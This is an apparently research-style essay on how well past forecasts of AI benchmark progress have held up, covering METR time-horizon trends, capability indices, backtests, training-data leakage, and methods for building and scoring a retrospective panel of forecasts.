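METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) revised the figures using a larger set of tasks. GPT-4's time horizon fell to 3.5 minutes and o3's rose to 121 minutes, so the first backtest, which looks good on the old tasks, looks poor on the new ones.

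Nobody could have made the first of these forecasts in March 2023, because METR had not yet built its measure. It later wrote 66 very short tasks, partly to include the older models. Hindsight can also affect the choice of benchmark. According to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, horizons doubled every 143 days among 2024 models on METR's tasks, but about every 70 days on SWE-bench Verified. An analyst who already knows how fast AI progressed could easily settle on whichever benchmark matches that speed.

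The choice of curve can also bring hindsight into a backtest. A straight line through the time horizons of GPT-2 and GPT-4, plotted in minutes rather than doublings, predicts about 8 minutes for o3. METR prefers an exponential because it fits the data from 2019 to 2025 much better than a straight line does. That is a sensible reason to use an exponential now, but a backtest with a 2023 cutoff is supposed to exclude most of the data that support it.

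The choice of cutoff matters most when scores jump, as they did on MATH with Minerva. Reporting errors for every cutoff reduces this problem, but only a forecast published before the outcome rules out all three kinds of hindsight.

### Predicting scores from computing power

David Owen of Epoch AI ran an early systematic backtest in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024). He fitted S-shaped curves relating the computing power used to train a model to its scores on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 varied tasks. He used the curves to predict the scores of models trained with about ten times as much computing power.

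His average error was about 6 percentage points for the overall score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 difficult tasks, and about 18 points for individual tasks. Some improvement is what we'd expect from averaging, since a task that improves early can offset one that improves late. If the errors on different tasks were unrelated, though, averaging 23 of them would have reduced 18 points to

18 ÷ √23 ≈ 4

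The remaining error was larger than that, so the tasks probably shared some of it. Owen also found that scores are especially hard to predict before they reach the steep part of the S-curve. That is a problem for forecasters, who are often most interested in benchmarks that AI systems can barely do.

Owen's method is hard to apply today because companies no longer publish how much computing power they use to train most leading models. It also leaves out the computing power a model uses while answering, which has become much more important since his study.

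### A two-step forecast and its result

Pimpale and colleagues replaced computing power with something everyone knows, the release date. They tried predicting scores from the date directly, but they also tried going through a general measure of capability:

capability = c × date + d

score = σ(e × capability + f)

The constants c, d, e and f are fitted to past data, and σ is the S-shaped function from before. The first line was fitted only to models that held the record when they came out, and the second curve to all models. One advantage of using all models in the second step is that weaker models also provide data on how capability translates into scores.

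They tested two measures of capability. One was the Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. The other was the main common factor in models' scores across benchmarks. For the backtest, they sorted 38 models by release date into four equal groups. They fitted the curves to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted them to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error for record-setting models on six benchmarks, in percentage points.

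| Measure of capability | Starting from computing power | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None (one step) | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Common factor | 10.5 | 8.2 |

These errors probably understate how far off the method could be a year ahead. Few models in each group had set records, and some of the test periods lasted only two months. The lowest of six errors also tends to be low partly by chance. But Pimpale and colleagues chose the second-best method for their actual forecast, because almost every public model had an Elo rating.

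That forecast, published in February 2025, was for January 2026. AI Digest's survey had closed a month before publication and covered the same three benchmarks, so the formula's predictions can be compared directly with those of the survey's respondents.

| Benchmark | Two-step forecast | Survey median | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 66% | 62% | 82% |
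| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

On SWE-bench Verified, the formula missed by 6 points. (The paper's introduction gives the forecast as 85%, which would be a miss of 4 points.) On the first two benchmarks, the formula's two fitted curves erred in the same direction as the crowd of a few hundred people, but by slightly less. The crowd did far better than the formula on RE-Bench. Pimpale and colleagues warned that their forecast for that benchmark might be too low because the data came from METR, which had put little effort into getting the best performance out of the models.

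They had also warned that reasoning models, which use extra computing power to work through a problem before answering, could make all their forecasts too low. This may have happened on Cybench, but the SWE-bench Verified forecast was too high even though reasoning models became the norm.

Their forecasts of dates were much less certain. They expected a RE-Bench score of 1 around December 2026, with a 95% range from August 2025 to May 2033. If Gemini 3 Pro's score on five of the seven tasks counts, AI reached that score about a year earlier than expected, but within the range. Because the range covers almost eight years, this result is only weak evidence about the method's accuracy.

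Grading the forecast of 54% on SWE-bench Verified, for agents in a simple scaffold, would mean running newer models in that same scaffold.

### Many benchmarks on one scale

Scores on a single benchmark approach the maximum within a few years. The Epoch Capabilities Index covers a longer period by combining benchmarks that overlapped in time. If one model was run on an easy test and a medium one, and a later model on the medium test and a hard one, their scores on the medium test link all three tests.

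The index uses Ho and colleagues' formula, in which a score depends on the gap between a model's capability and a benchmark's difficulty. The formula doesn't fix the scale, since adding the same number to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, to 0 and its steepness to 1. Epoch AI rescales the results for the public index.

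On the original scale, the best models improved by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. That is about the distance from GPT-4.5 (2.09) to GPT-5 (2.65). The calculation doesn't use dates, so it doesn't assume a steady rise. But the difficulty of the newest benchmarks is uncertain, because nearly every model scores close to zero on them and such scores give little evidence of how hard a test is.

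The evidence that progress has since accelerated is mixed. The strongest claim is METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace since October 2025 has been double that of the previous 19 months, as reported in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can check only part of the case.

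The forum post *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) shows that the points on METR's chart also fit a single jump, when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. METR argues against a jump alone. A jump raises later forecasts by a fixed amount, while a steeper slope raises them more each year.

Extrapolations also depend on the measure chosen, and for now a forecaster could justify either a faster trend or an unchanged one. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes a METR note of 5 December about data from OpenAI. The company's figures for perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, depart from their earlier trend, but the Epoch Capabilities Index and a similar index, MCI, do not. To explain this difference, METR hypothesizes that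 models differ in how well they use additional output.

### METR's trend after 20 months

METR published its trend in March 2025. The first version of its paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), put the best model's horizon at about 50 minutes, and the long-run doubling time was about seven months. Starting from a round figure of one hour, the trend predicts

2^(20/7) ≈ 7 hours

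by November 2026. Kinniment and colleagues reported that month that public models had reached up to 27 hours, nearly four times as much. Uncertainty about the doubling time doesn't explain the gap. METR's 95% interval of 166 to 240 days gives a range of about 6 to 13 hours.

Other trends available in 2025 did better. METR had noticed that the doubling time might have fallen to four months in 2024, as it repeated in METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). Ho and colleagues' capability scores provide another forecast, because they found a close relationship between those scores and METR's horizons:

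horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × capability − 4.58)

GPT-5 scored 2.65 in October 2025. Adding 13 months of growth at 0.55 units a year gives about 3.25, which converts to 27 hours. The trend line was slightly higher at the time, at about 2.75, and starting from there gives 39 hours.

| Trend | Predicted horizon in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| METR's long-run trend, doubling every 7 months | 7 hours |
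| METR's possible faster trend, doubling every 4 months | 32 hours |
| Capability trend of Ho and colleagues, converted to hours | 27 to 39 hours |
| Reported by Kinniment and colleagues | Up to 27 hours |

The match with the capability trend is partly luck, since a difference of 0.1 units in the starting score changes the prediction by almost half. The prediction also covered only 13 months. Still, the faster trends clearly predicted better than the slower one. In March 2025 it was hard to know which trend to use, because the faster trend rested on about a year of data. By August, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) estimated a doubling time of 135 days for that year, compared with about 185 in 2024 and 210 historically. Starting from one hour in March, doubling every 135 days would give about 23 hours.

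The reported 27 hours comes from new, harder tasks, so the comparison with the original trend isn't exact. The old tasks become unreliable above 16 hours, so METR could not have used them. The earlier revision of the tasks raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and cut the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR had timed humans on only five of the 31 longest tasks in that revised set and estimated the rest. The human times for the newest tasks are also mostly estimates (Faisal 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*).

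*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculates that a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Dividing 27 hours by 2.3 still leaves almost 12, well above the predicted 7. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis.

The long-run trend was too slow on both METR's original tasks and its revised ones, though by how much is less certain. On the original tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4.8 hours in November 2025, when the trend predicted about 2.2. On the revised tasks, the model released in February 2026 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, when the trend predicted 3. Even the lower bound of its confidence interval was 5.3 hours.

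Doublings of the time horizon may also not all represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This could help explain why the backtest from GPT-4 to o3 failed on the revised tasks, since a modest improvement would have carried models quickly through that range. It can't explain the fast growth since then, because horizons were already beyond 30 minutes.

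METR's paper also projected that the horizon would reach one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Getting there from 27 hours takes another 2.6 doublings. Even at the old pace of seven months per doubling, the horizon would reach a month by about May 2028. At the 3.6 months per doubling that Kinniment and colleagues now report, it would do so by about September 2027.

A correct forecast of this measure may not correctly predict what AI can do at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons at an 80% success rate with data from inside two companies. The horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as those on OpenAI's real tasks and 41 times as long as those on Google's. The benchmark figures were converted from capability scores, not measured by METR, so the exact ratios are uncertain. But the gap is large enough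 that forecasters should say which kind of task they are predicting.

### When AI would match superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which tests how well AI systems and people estimate the probabilities of future events. In October 2025, the institute extended the linear trend in the best AI scores and projected that they would match superforecasters' scores in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

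Reports of parity came in July 2026, about four months before the central date. That is a good result for a linear extrapolation made nine months earlier, but the interval covered just over two years, so falling inside it was not difficult. The date is also that of the first system to reach the human score, so luck may have made it earlier, as it may have on LiveCodeBench Pro.

*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) points out that ForecastBench scores from different periods are not directly comparable because the questions change from round to round. A parity date therefore depends on how the organisers adjust for question difficulty.

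Wang and colleagues separately tested AI's forecasting skill by giving eight recent models 287 questions dated 1 July 2026. On the 54 questions that also appeared on the prediction market Polymarket, the best three models scored slightly better than the market. Across all the questions, though, the best model's squared error was only about 31% lower than that of a forecaster who always answers 50%.

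### Why language models may already know the answers

Backtests can overstate how well an AI system forecasts if it was trained on information from after the forecast date. An analyst could ask a model trained in 2026 to forecast the SWE-bench Verified record for January 2026 as if it were January 2025, and repeat this for hundreds of benchmarks and dates. But the model's training data probably includes the record of 80.9%, and an instruction to ignore later events doesn't erase what the model learned from them. Even if the data didn't include that score, the model may have learned that reasoning models succeeded, which would improve its forecasts for every benchmark they affected.

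Wang and colleagues conclude that a question must be dated after the model's training ends. They also checked for leaks by asking the models the questions without search tools. The best model scored 55 on a scale where always saying 50% earns 50 and perfect forecasts earn 100. A model that remembered many of the outcomes would have scored much higher.

Web search creates further leaks. An old address may now show an updated page, and a search engine may rank a page highly because of events after the supposed forecast date. Wang and colleagues used a second AI model to screen web pages by date, and it withheld 16% of about 300,000. When they repeated the review on 3,087 pages with more computing effort, they found 14 that had passed the first review but revealed later information. That is under half a percent, but one page with a benchmark score is enough to reveal the answer.

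Screening can also distort the test in the other direction. In an earlier system, the filter was given the correct answer and withheld a genuine forecast of an award nomination because it matched the outcome, even though the forecast was published two days before the announcement. Wang and colleagues therefore give their filter neither the question nor the answer.

These precautions work for short horizons but not for the long forecasts that a retrospective panel most needs, because a fair test of a four-year forecast requires a model whose training ended at least four years ago.

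## Combining the records into one retrospective panel

For horizons of several years, the fairest evidence is therefore a collection of forecasts that people wrote down at the time. Quite a few benchmark forecasts have resolved, although Sarma and colleagues listed a lack of resolved forecasts among the field's weaknesses in 2026. These forecasts are in separate records that use different questions, ranges and scoring rules.

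### Choosing the forecasts

The panel's builder should write the inclusion rules before looking up any outcomes. For benchmarks, the rules could require a named test, a date, a number or probability, and a public record that predates the result. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), commissioned by Open Philanthropy, was a similar exercise on forecasts made at least ten years ahead about technology, the economy, population and other subjects. It drew the forecasts from 16 documents and required each to have a clear time frame, a date that had already passed, an identifiable method and specific language.

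Anyone choosing AI forecasts now already knows some of the outcomes, such as the sharp rise in MATH scores. Compilers can reduce the resulting bias by including every eligible forecast from a source, publishing their rules first, and having one person collect the forecasts while another looks up the outcomes. In a review of its own staff's predictions about grants, Open Philanthropy warned that the scored predictions were not a random sample and that people had typically graded their own. Both warnings apply to several of the AI records, including the grading of *AI 2027* and Todd's scorecard.

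A panel should also report how many forecasts nobody could grade. Mullins had 761 usable forecasts but could establish the outcomes of only 435, of which 152 (35%) came true at about the right time. The success rate for all 761 could be anywhere from 20%, if every ungraded forecast failed, to 63%, if they all succeeded.

The choice of questions matters as much as the choice of forecasts. A panel limited to benchmarks that people still discuss would leave out tests like SQuAD, where progress stopped and most of the forecasts were too high, and so would make forecasters look more cautious about AI than they were. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) suggests that people with opposing views take turns nominating questions. For AI, someone who expects rapid progress and someone who expects a slowdown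 could each pick half the benchmarks.

### Recording and scoring them

Each row of the panel needs enough information for a stranger to redo the scoring. For Hypermind's first MATH forecast, the row would give the forecasters (a crowd of 60 to 70 people), the date of the forecast (about August 2021), the date it refers to (30 June 2022), the version of the test, the starting score (6.9%) and the median forecast (12.7%). It would also include the crowd's range, with a note that the website limited how wide that range could be.

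The starting score belongs there because the grader's choice of it can change a forecast's measured skill, which ranged from 0.23 to 0.73 for one forecast in the AI Digest survey. The number of forecasters matters too, because a crowd's average usually beats most of its members. Tetlock and colleagues found that averaging helped most at their longest horizon, 25 years. A panel that compared individuals' short forecasts with crowds' long ones would therefore make long-range forecasting look easier than it is.

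The forecaster's stated confidence is the easiest detail to lose. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) collected 81 predictions from the 1990s about military technology in 2020. Many had caveats, such as that a technology was possible if research went well. Kott and Perconti rewrote these as plain statements that the technology would exist, which made them easier to grade but made it impossible to measure calibration.

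The compiler next puts the errors on a common scale. They can convert percentage scores to logits and measure errors in task time horizons in doublings. Where a forecaster gave a full distribution, they can record the percentile of that distribution at which the outcome fell, which works for any kind of quantity. The compiler then calculates at least two baselines for each row, no change and a continued trend, using only data that existed on the day of the forecast.

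Finally, the compiler applies the scoring rule chosen at the start. Averaging the errors for each benchmark and date before averaging across benchmarks keeps a survey with 400 respondents from outweighing all the other forecasts. The result also needs a margin of error, which most comparisons of AI forecasts get wrong.

### How many independent forecasts there are

Forecast errors tend to go together, since one general advance in AI affects many tests at once. A standard formula gives the number of independent forecasts that would carry the same information about the average error:

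effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of forecasts and r is the average correlation between their errors. If r is 0, every forecast counts in full. If r is 1, they all count as a single forecast. For sixteen forecasts with a correlation of 0.6, the effective number is

16 ÷ (1 + 15 × 0.6) = 16 ÷ 10 = 1.6

Adding more forecasts of the same kind barely helps, since even a thousand would be worth only 1.67.

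Suppose the sixteen forecasts were too low by 12 percentage points on average, and individual errors had a standard deviation of 20 points. If the errors were independent, the standard error of the average would be 20 ÷ √16 = 5 points, and an average of 12 would be strong evidence of bias. With an effective number of 1.6, the standard error is about 16 points, so the same average could easily be due to chance.

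Nobody has measured r for a broad set of benchmark forecasts. One common factor accounts for about 80% of the variance in models' scores, but forecasters may have anticipated much of that shared progress, so this figure doesn't determine r. A compiler can try several values. At a correlation of 0.3, the sixteen forecasts would be equivalent to 2.9 independent ones, and at 0.1, to 6.4. A compiler can also resample the panel in blocks, drawing all the forecasts for one year together, to see how much the average changes. The resulting margin of error would be rough, though, because the data cover only four or five distinct years.

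This problem can easily arise even in careful work, such as the study by Tetlock and colleagues. They asked 42 questions about whether a country (or, in a few cases, a terrorist group) would become a declared nuclear power, each at three horizons, and ran some of their significance tests as if the resulting 126 outcomes were independent. Only ten outcomes were positive, and they came from three countries. Pakistan's tests in 1998 accounted for five of them, so a forecaster who had thought hard about that one country would have looked skilful on five outcomes.

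### Scoring before the deadline

A prediction that something will happen by 2030 can come true in 2026, but it can't fail until the end of 2030. Grading only the questions that already have an answer therefore makes forecasters seem to have expected progress that was too slow.

Suppose a forecaster knows that each of twenty milestones has a 30% chance of happening between January 2025 and the end of 2030, spread evenly at 5 percentage points a year. By the end of 2026, two have happened, as she expected.

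| Method of scoring | Questions scored | Her forecast | Share that happened | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2026, only questions with an answer | 2 | 30% | 100% | 0.49 |
| End of 2026, all questions, chance by that date | 20 | 10% | 10% | 0.09 |
| End of 2030, all questions | 20 | 30% | 30% | 0.21 |

The early scorecard gives a perfect forecaster a much worse score than someone who always says 50%. Scoring every question at one cut-off date fixes this, as the second row shows.

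The Metaculus questions about dates show how looking only at resolved questions can mislead. Of the seven that had resolved, five did so before the 25th percentile of the forecast, which on its own would suggest that forecasters seriously underestimated AI progress. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* also looked at all 41 questions, resolved or not, and found four that the community had given a 25% to 50% chance of resolving by the time of its analysis. One of those four had resolved, which is consistent with the one or two that forecasters would have expected.

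The same bias affects forecasts of scores. Scores on FrontierMath have already passed the LEAP experts' median forecast for January 2031, but we can't tell from this alone whether their forecasts for that date were generally too low.

An early grader can also make the opposite mistake of counting predictions as failures before they are due. Kott and Perconti published their grades in 2018, two years before the forecasts' target date. If their experts marked a forecast as untrue because the technology did not exist yet, the grades may be slightly too low.

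Some forecasters gave a probability only for the final date. A compiler could estimate the probability for an earlier date by assuming a constant risk, so that a 30% chance over six years becomes 1 − 0.7^(1/3), or 11%, over two. But people don't reliably reason this way. When Tetlock and colleagues used the same assumption to predict people's 10-year and 25-year answers from their 5-year ones, they were off by 8 percentage points on average. Waiting for the final date is safer, as is asking for several dates at the start, as LEAP does. Gruetzemacher and colleagues left open whether near-term progress can validate long-term forecasts before they resolve. Asking for several dates partly answers this, because near-term progress can then test the same forecasters' near-term predictions, but their long-term forecasts could still fail for other reasons.

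### Separating horizon from period and benchmark

Sorting a panel by horizon to see how fast the errors grow can give badly misleading results. A forecast's horizon is the date it refers to minus the date it was made, so changing the horizon always changes at least one of the two dates. In the AI records, most of the three- and four-year forecasts that have resolved date from 2021 or 2022, before ChatGPT. Many of the one-year forecasts date from 2025, when forecasters had seen several years of rapid progress. The long forecasts are also mainly about MATH, and the recent short ones about software and computer use.

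Repeated forecasts of the same target help to separate these effects. MATH has enough of them for a small comparison:

| Date of forecast | For June 2023 | For June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| August 2021 (Hypermind) | 22 months ahead, 49 points too low | 46 months ahead, 43 to 48 points too low |
| July 2022 (Steinhardt for 2023, Metaculus for 2025) | 11 months ahead, 3 points too high | 35 months ahead, 7 to 12 points too low |

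Within each row, where the forecast date is the same, looking two years further ahead made little difference to the error in 2021 and added between 3 and 9 points in 2022. Within each column, where the target is the same, forecasts made eleven months later had smaller errors, by about 45 points for 2023 and 36 points for 2025. This supports the earlier impression that, on MATH, having seen Minerva's result mattered more than how far ahead the forecast looked. The comparison is imperfect because the forecasters differ between rows and scores near 100% leave little room for large errors.

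Data from other subjects show the same need for repeated forecasts. In *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, niplav tested whether predictions are more accurate when made closer to a question's resolution, using records from Metaculus and PredictionBook, a site where people log personal predictions. Across all forecasts, they were more accurate on Metaculus but not on PredictionBook. When questions with short and long lifetimes were compared, the result was unclear on Metaculus, and PredictionBook again showed no improvement. Only the comparison of early and late forecasts on the same question showed better accuracy closer to resolution on both sites. People may choose easier questions when they forecast further ahead, which would hide the loss of accuracy at long horizons in the other two comparisons.

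### Long-range forecasts in other fields

Forecasters in other fields have records covering decades, but *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) concluded that past forecasts of ten years or more could teach little. Many were too vague to grade, such as one from 1964 that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988. Hardly any came with a probability, and most had no baseline to show how difficult they were. Benchmark forecasts avoid most of these problems, but they share the problem of weak incentives, as Hypermind's average reward of about $8 suggests.

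Muehlhauser also had doubts about the Mullins study, which he had commissioned. Mullins counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast horizon on either side of the predicted date. A ten-year forecast could be off by three years, and a thirty-year forecast by nine, and still count as successful.

| Horizon | Forecasts graded | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 47 | 34% |
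| 11 to 20 years | 128 | 33% |
| Over 20 years | 260 | 36% |

Mullins concluded that forecasts were no more accurate over one time frame than another. But the permitted error grows with the horizon, so we would expect a constant success rate if errors in years grew in proportion to the horizon. Forecasts would then be substantially less accurate at longer horizons.

An earlier study by the same company used the same 30% rule. According to Kott and Perconti, it found success rates of 38% to 39% for technology forecasts up to ten years ahead but only 14% for longer ones, compared with 37% for long-range technology forecasts in Mullins's study. The difference probably comes from the choice of documents, since both figures are for the same subject matter. Success rates in the 16 documents ranged from 0% to 100%, although some documents contained only a few forecasts.

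The 30% rule treats every prediction as one about timing. Muehlhauser objects, in a note published by Open Philanthropy, that this often leads to counterintuitive results, but the rule at least lets us compare an AI forecast with the older ones. In August 2021, the Hypermind crowd expected a score of 52% on MATH in June 2025. That was 46 months away, so the rule allows an error of 14 months. The record score passed 52% between 24 and 35 months early, so the forecast fails. About two-thirds of Mullins's forecasts also failed, which makes this famous miss look less unusual. However, her forecasts were about equally likely to be too early or too late, so there is no sign that people generally underestimate change over long periods.

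Tetlock and colleagues provide the best comparison of forecast horizons, because the same people forecast the same events 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. In 1988 and 1997, small groups of specialists and other well-informed people estimated the probability that countries would declare themselves nuclear powers. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders. The table compares their Brier scores with those of a rule that always predicts no change.

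| Horizon | Nuclear status: forecasters | No change | Skill | Borders: forecasters | No change | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.03 | 0.02 | Below 0 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 10 years | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.46 |
| 25 years | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.35 |

The forecasters' errors more than doubled between 5-year and 25-year forecasts. Their skill relative to the no-change rule did not fall steadily, because that rule also did worse as more countries changed. The Hypermind forecasts for MATH followed a similar pattern.

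For borders, the skill at 25 years is only 0.12 against a harder baseline that assigns every case the true frequency of change. Nobody could have known that frequency in 1997, so the fair figure is probably between 0.12 and 0.35.

Specialists did better than the others on nuclear weapons but not on borders, so experts in one subject may forecast well while experts in another do not. The study also covered only 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Its designers chose quantities that change slowly, to give forecasters a reasonable chance. Benchmark scores change quickly, so even a good record of forecasting national borders 25 years ahead is weak evidence about four-year forecasts of AI.

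### What the panel shows so far

The table below combines results from the earlier cases. A positive error or an outcome percentile above 50 means that AI scored higher than forecast. "n/c" marks a cell whose value isn't comparable with the rest of its column or can't be calculated from the published figures.

| Forecast | Horizon | Error in points | Error in logits | Outcome percentile | Skill against no change |
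|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, SWE-bench Verified | About 3 months | −10.5 | −0.66 | n/c | −3.2 to 0.16 |
| LEAP experts, FrontierMath | About 5 months | +9.7 | +0.42 | Just under 75 | 0.55 |
| Hypermind 2021, MMLU | 10 months | +10.4 | +0.44 | n/c | 0.56 |
| Hypermind 2021, MATH | 10 months | +37.6 | +1.94 | n/c | 0.13 |
| Metaculus tournament, 10 benchmark questions | 10 months | n/c | n/c | 65 | n/c |
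| AI Digest, average of 4 benchmarks | 12 months | +6.6 | +0.27 | n/c | 0.67 |
| Metaculus tournament, 11 benchmark questions | 22 months | n/c | n/c | 47 | n/c |
| Hypermind 2021, MATH | 22 months | +48.6 | +2.15 | n/c | 0.22 |
| Persuasion Tournament experts, 3 benchmarks | About 2 years | n/c | n/c | 70 | n/c |
| Persuasion Tournament superforecasters, 3 benchmarks | About 2 years | n/c | n/c | 88 | n/c |
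| Hypermind 2021, MATH | 34 months | +39 to +64 | +1.63 to +3.70 | n/c | 0.27 to 0.38 |
| Metaculus 2022, MATH | 35 months | +7 to +12 | At least +0.91 | n/c | 0.76 to 0.85 |
| Hypermind 2021, MATH | 46 months | +43 to +48 | At least +2.82 | n/c | 0.48 to 0.51 |
| Samotsvety 2021, MATH | About 5 years | Over +44 | Over +2.89 | Above 75 | Below 0.5 |
| AI Impacts 2016, 32 milestones | 5.5 years | n/c | n/c | n/c | n/c |

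The gaps have different causes. *AI 2027* gave no distribution. Hypermind's website limited how wide a forecast could be, so percentiles from those forecasts would not be fair. AI Digest published individual ranges but no combined one. The Metaculus tournament mixed percentages with other units. The Persuasion Tournament's percentiles come from the probabilities that the Forecasting Research Institute published, using the same method as before. The AI Impacts milestones have yes-or-no answers, so they need a Brier score.

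For forecasts made about one year ahead, the fairest sample is Hypermind's four forecasts for 2022 and AI Digest's four percentage questions for 2025, because each set was complete before the results arrived. The median error was about 9 percentage points and the mean was 12, with MATH accounting for much of the difference. Six of the eight forecasts were too low. If each had been equally likely to be too low or too high, six or more would be too low about 14% of the time, and somewhat more often if the errors were correlated. Results on the ten-month questions in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* also suggest that forecasts tended to be too low. Forecasters probably underestimated benchmark progress one year ahead, though usually not by much. On the questions with a usable starting score, they mostly did far better than a prediction of no change.

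The two-year results conflict. Metaculus forecasters had no overall bias, while both groups in the Persuasion Tournament expected too little progress. The difference may come from the benchmarks, since many of the Metaculus questions were about vision, where progress was slower, while the Persuasion Tournament questions were only about language models.

The only comparable results for forecasts made about three years ahead are for MATH. The forecast made before Minerva was at least 39 points too low, and the one made after it was at most 12 points too low. Averaging these errors would be meaningless, because the result would depend on how many forecasts from before and after that breakthrough the compiler happened to include.

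The panel has very little data on forecasts that look more than three years ahead. The Hypermind and Samotsvety forecasts were both more than 40 points too low, but they cover the same benchmark and come from the same year, so they count as little more than one observation. The AI Impacts milestones cover a wider range of abilities. The forecasts for them had a Brier score of 0.21, much better than the 0.31 for predicting no change, although the researchers were better at predicting how many milestones AI would reach than which ones.

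Gruetzemacher and colleagues define long-term forecasts as those more than five years ahead. By that definition, the panel does not yet contain any clearly long-term forecasts of benchmark scores. The first large group will be the Metaculus questions due on 13 December 2026, if the compiler can get the original forecasts from early 2021. If several of those prove too high, as seems likely, the errors in the panel's longest-range forecasts will be much less one-sided.

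## What counts as the outcome when benchmarks change

A score in a retrospective panel isn't a fixed property of an AI model. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, sets out what it depends on. In simplified form:

score = h(ability; setup, budget, grader) + error

Ability is what the model can do on the day of the test. The setup is its prompts and tools, the budget is the computing power it may use while answering, and the grader decides which answers are right. The function h is specific to one version of one benchmark. The equation lists what has to stay the same for two scores to be comparable, and Costa doesn't fit it to data. A change in any item on the list can turn a correct forecast into an incorrect one.

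| What changes | First result | Second result | Question affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | An early copy of Claude Mythos Preview did not complete both of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated cyberattacks | A later copy completed both | Can Mythos Preview complete both? |
| Test version | GPT-5 had a task time horizon of 2.3 hours on METR's original tasks | 3.6 hours on the revised tasks | Is it above 3 hours? |
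| Setup | o3 measured 94 minutes in METR's old testing software | 78 minutes in the new software, on the same tasks | Is it above 90 minutes? |
| Budget | The FrontierMath record was 40.7% with up to a million tokens per problem | Perhaps 52% with ten million | Is it above 50%? |
| Grader | Automatic tests reject a working software repair | An engineer would accept it | Did the model fix the fault? |
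| Date | OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025 | METR published its measurement in February 2026 | Does it count towards the 2025 record? |

Some of these differences are partly noise. The two confidence intervals for o3 overlap almost completely, although METR compared the results task by task and found that o3 did significantly better in the old software. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon instead rose from 122 to 164 minutes in the new software, so no single correction would make the two setups equivalent.

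Grading is a particular problem when another language model marks the answers. Yang, Hou and Yang tested eight such judges in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), and Costa cites their work as evidence that different judges can score identical answers differently.

An accepted outcome can also change later. In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had inflated recent models' 50% time horizons, and some fell by as much as 20%. The same question could therefore resolve differently in February and April, even though no model had changed.

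### Inference budgets

The largest controlled study of inference budgets comes from the UK AI Security Institute. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models on five benchmarks with far more tokens than evaluators usually allow. The models could also submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and a task counted as solved if any answer was right.

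| Benchmark | Usual token limit | Limit in the study | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench Hard (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

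The two software benchmarks gained little, partly because their usual limits were already high. The FrontierMath result is uncertain because the study used only 12 problems, so a gain of 11.7 points is about one and a half problems.

Even so, a gain of that size would make the LEAP experts look much more pessimistic about the same models. The 40.7% recorded for January 2026 fell just inside the typical expert's middle range of 23% to 41%. Adding 11.7 points would raise the outcome to 52.4%, well above that range.

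The effect probably grows over time. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving at smaller token budgets, while later models generally kept improving as the budget grew. A token limit that was generous at the time of a forecast may therefore lower the scores of the models tested when the forecast comes due. Feedback also affects scores. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points when the models were told whether each answer was right, but only 9 when they weren't.

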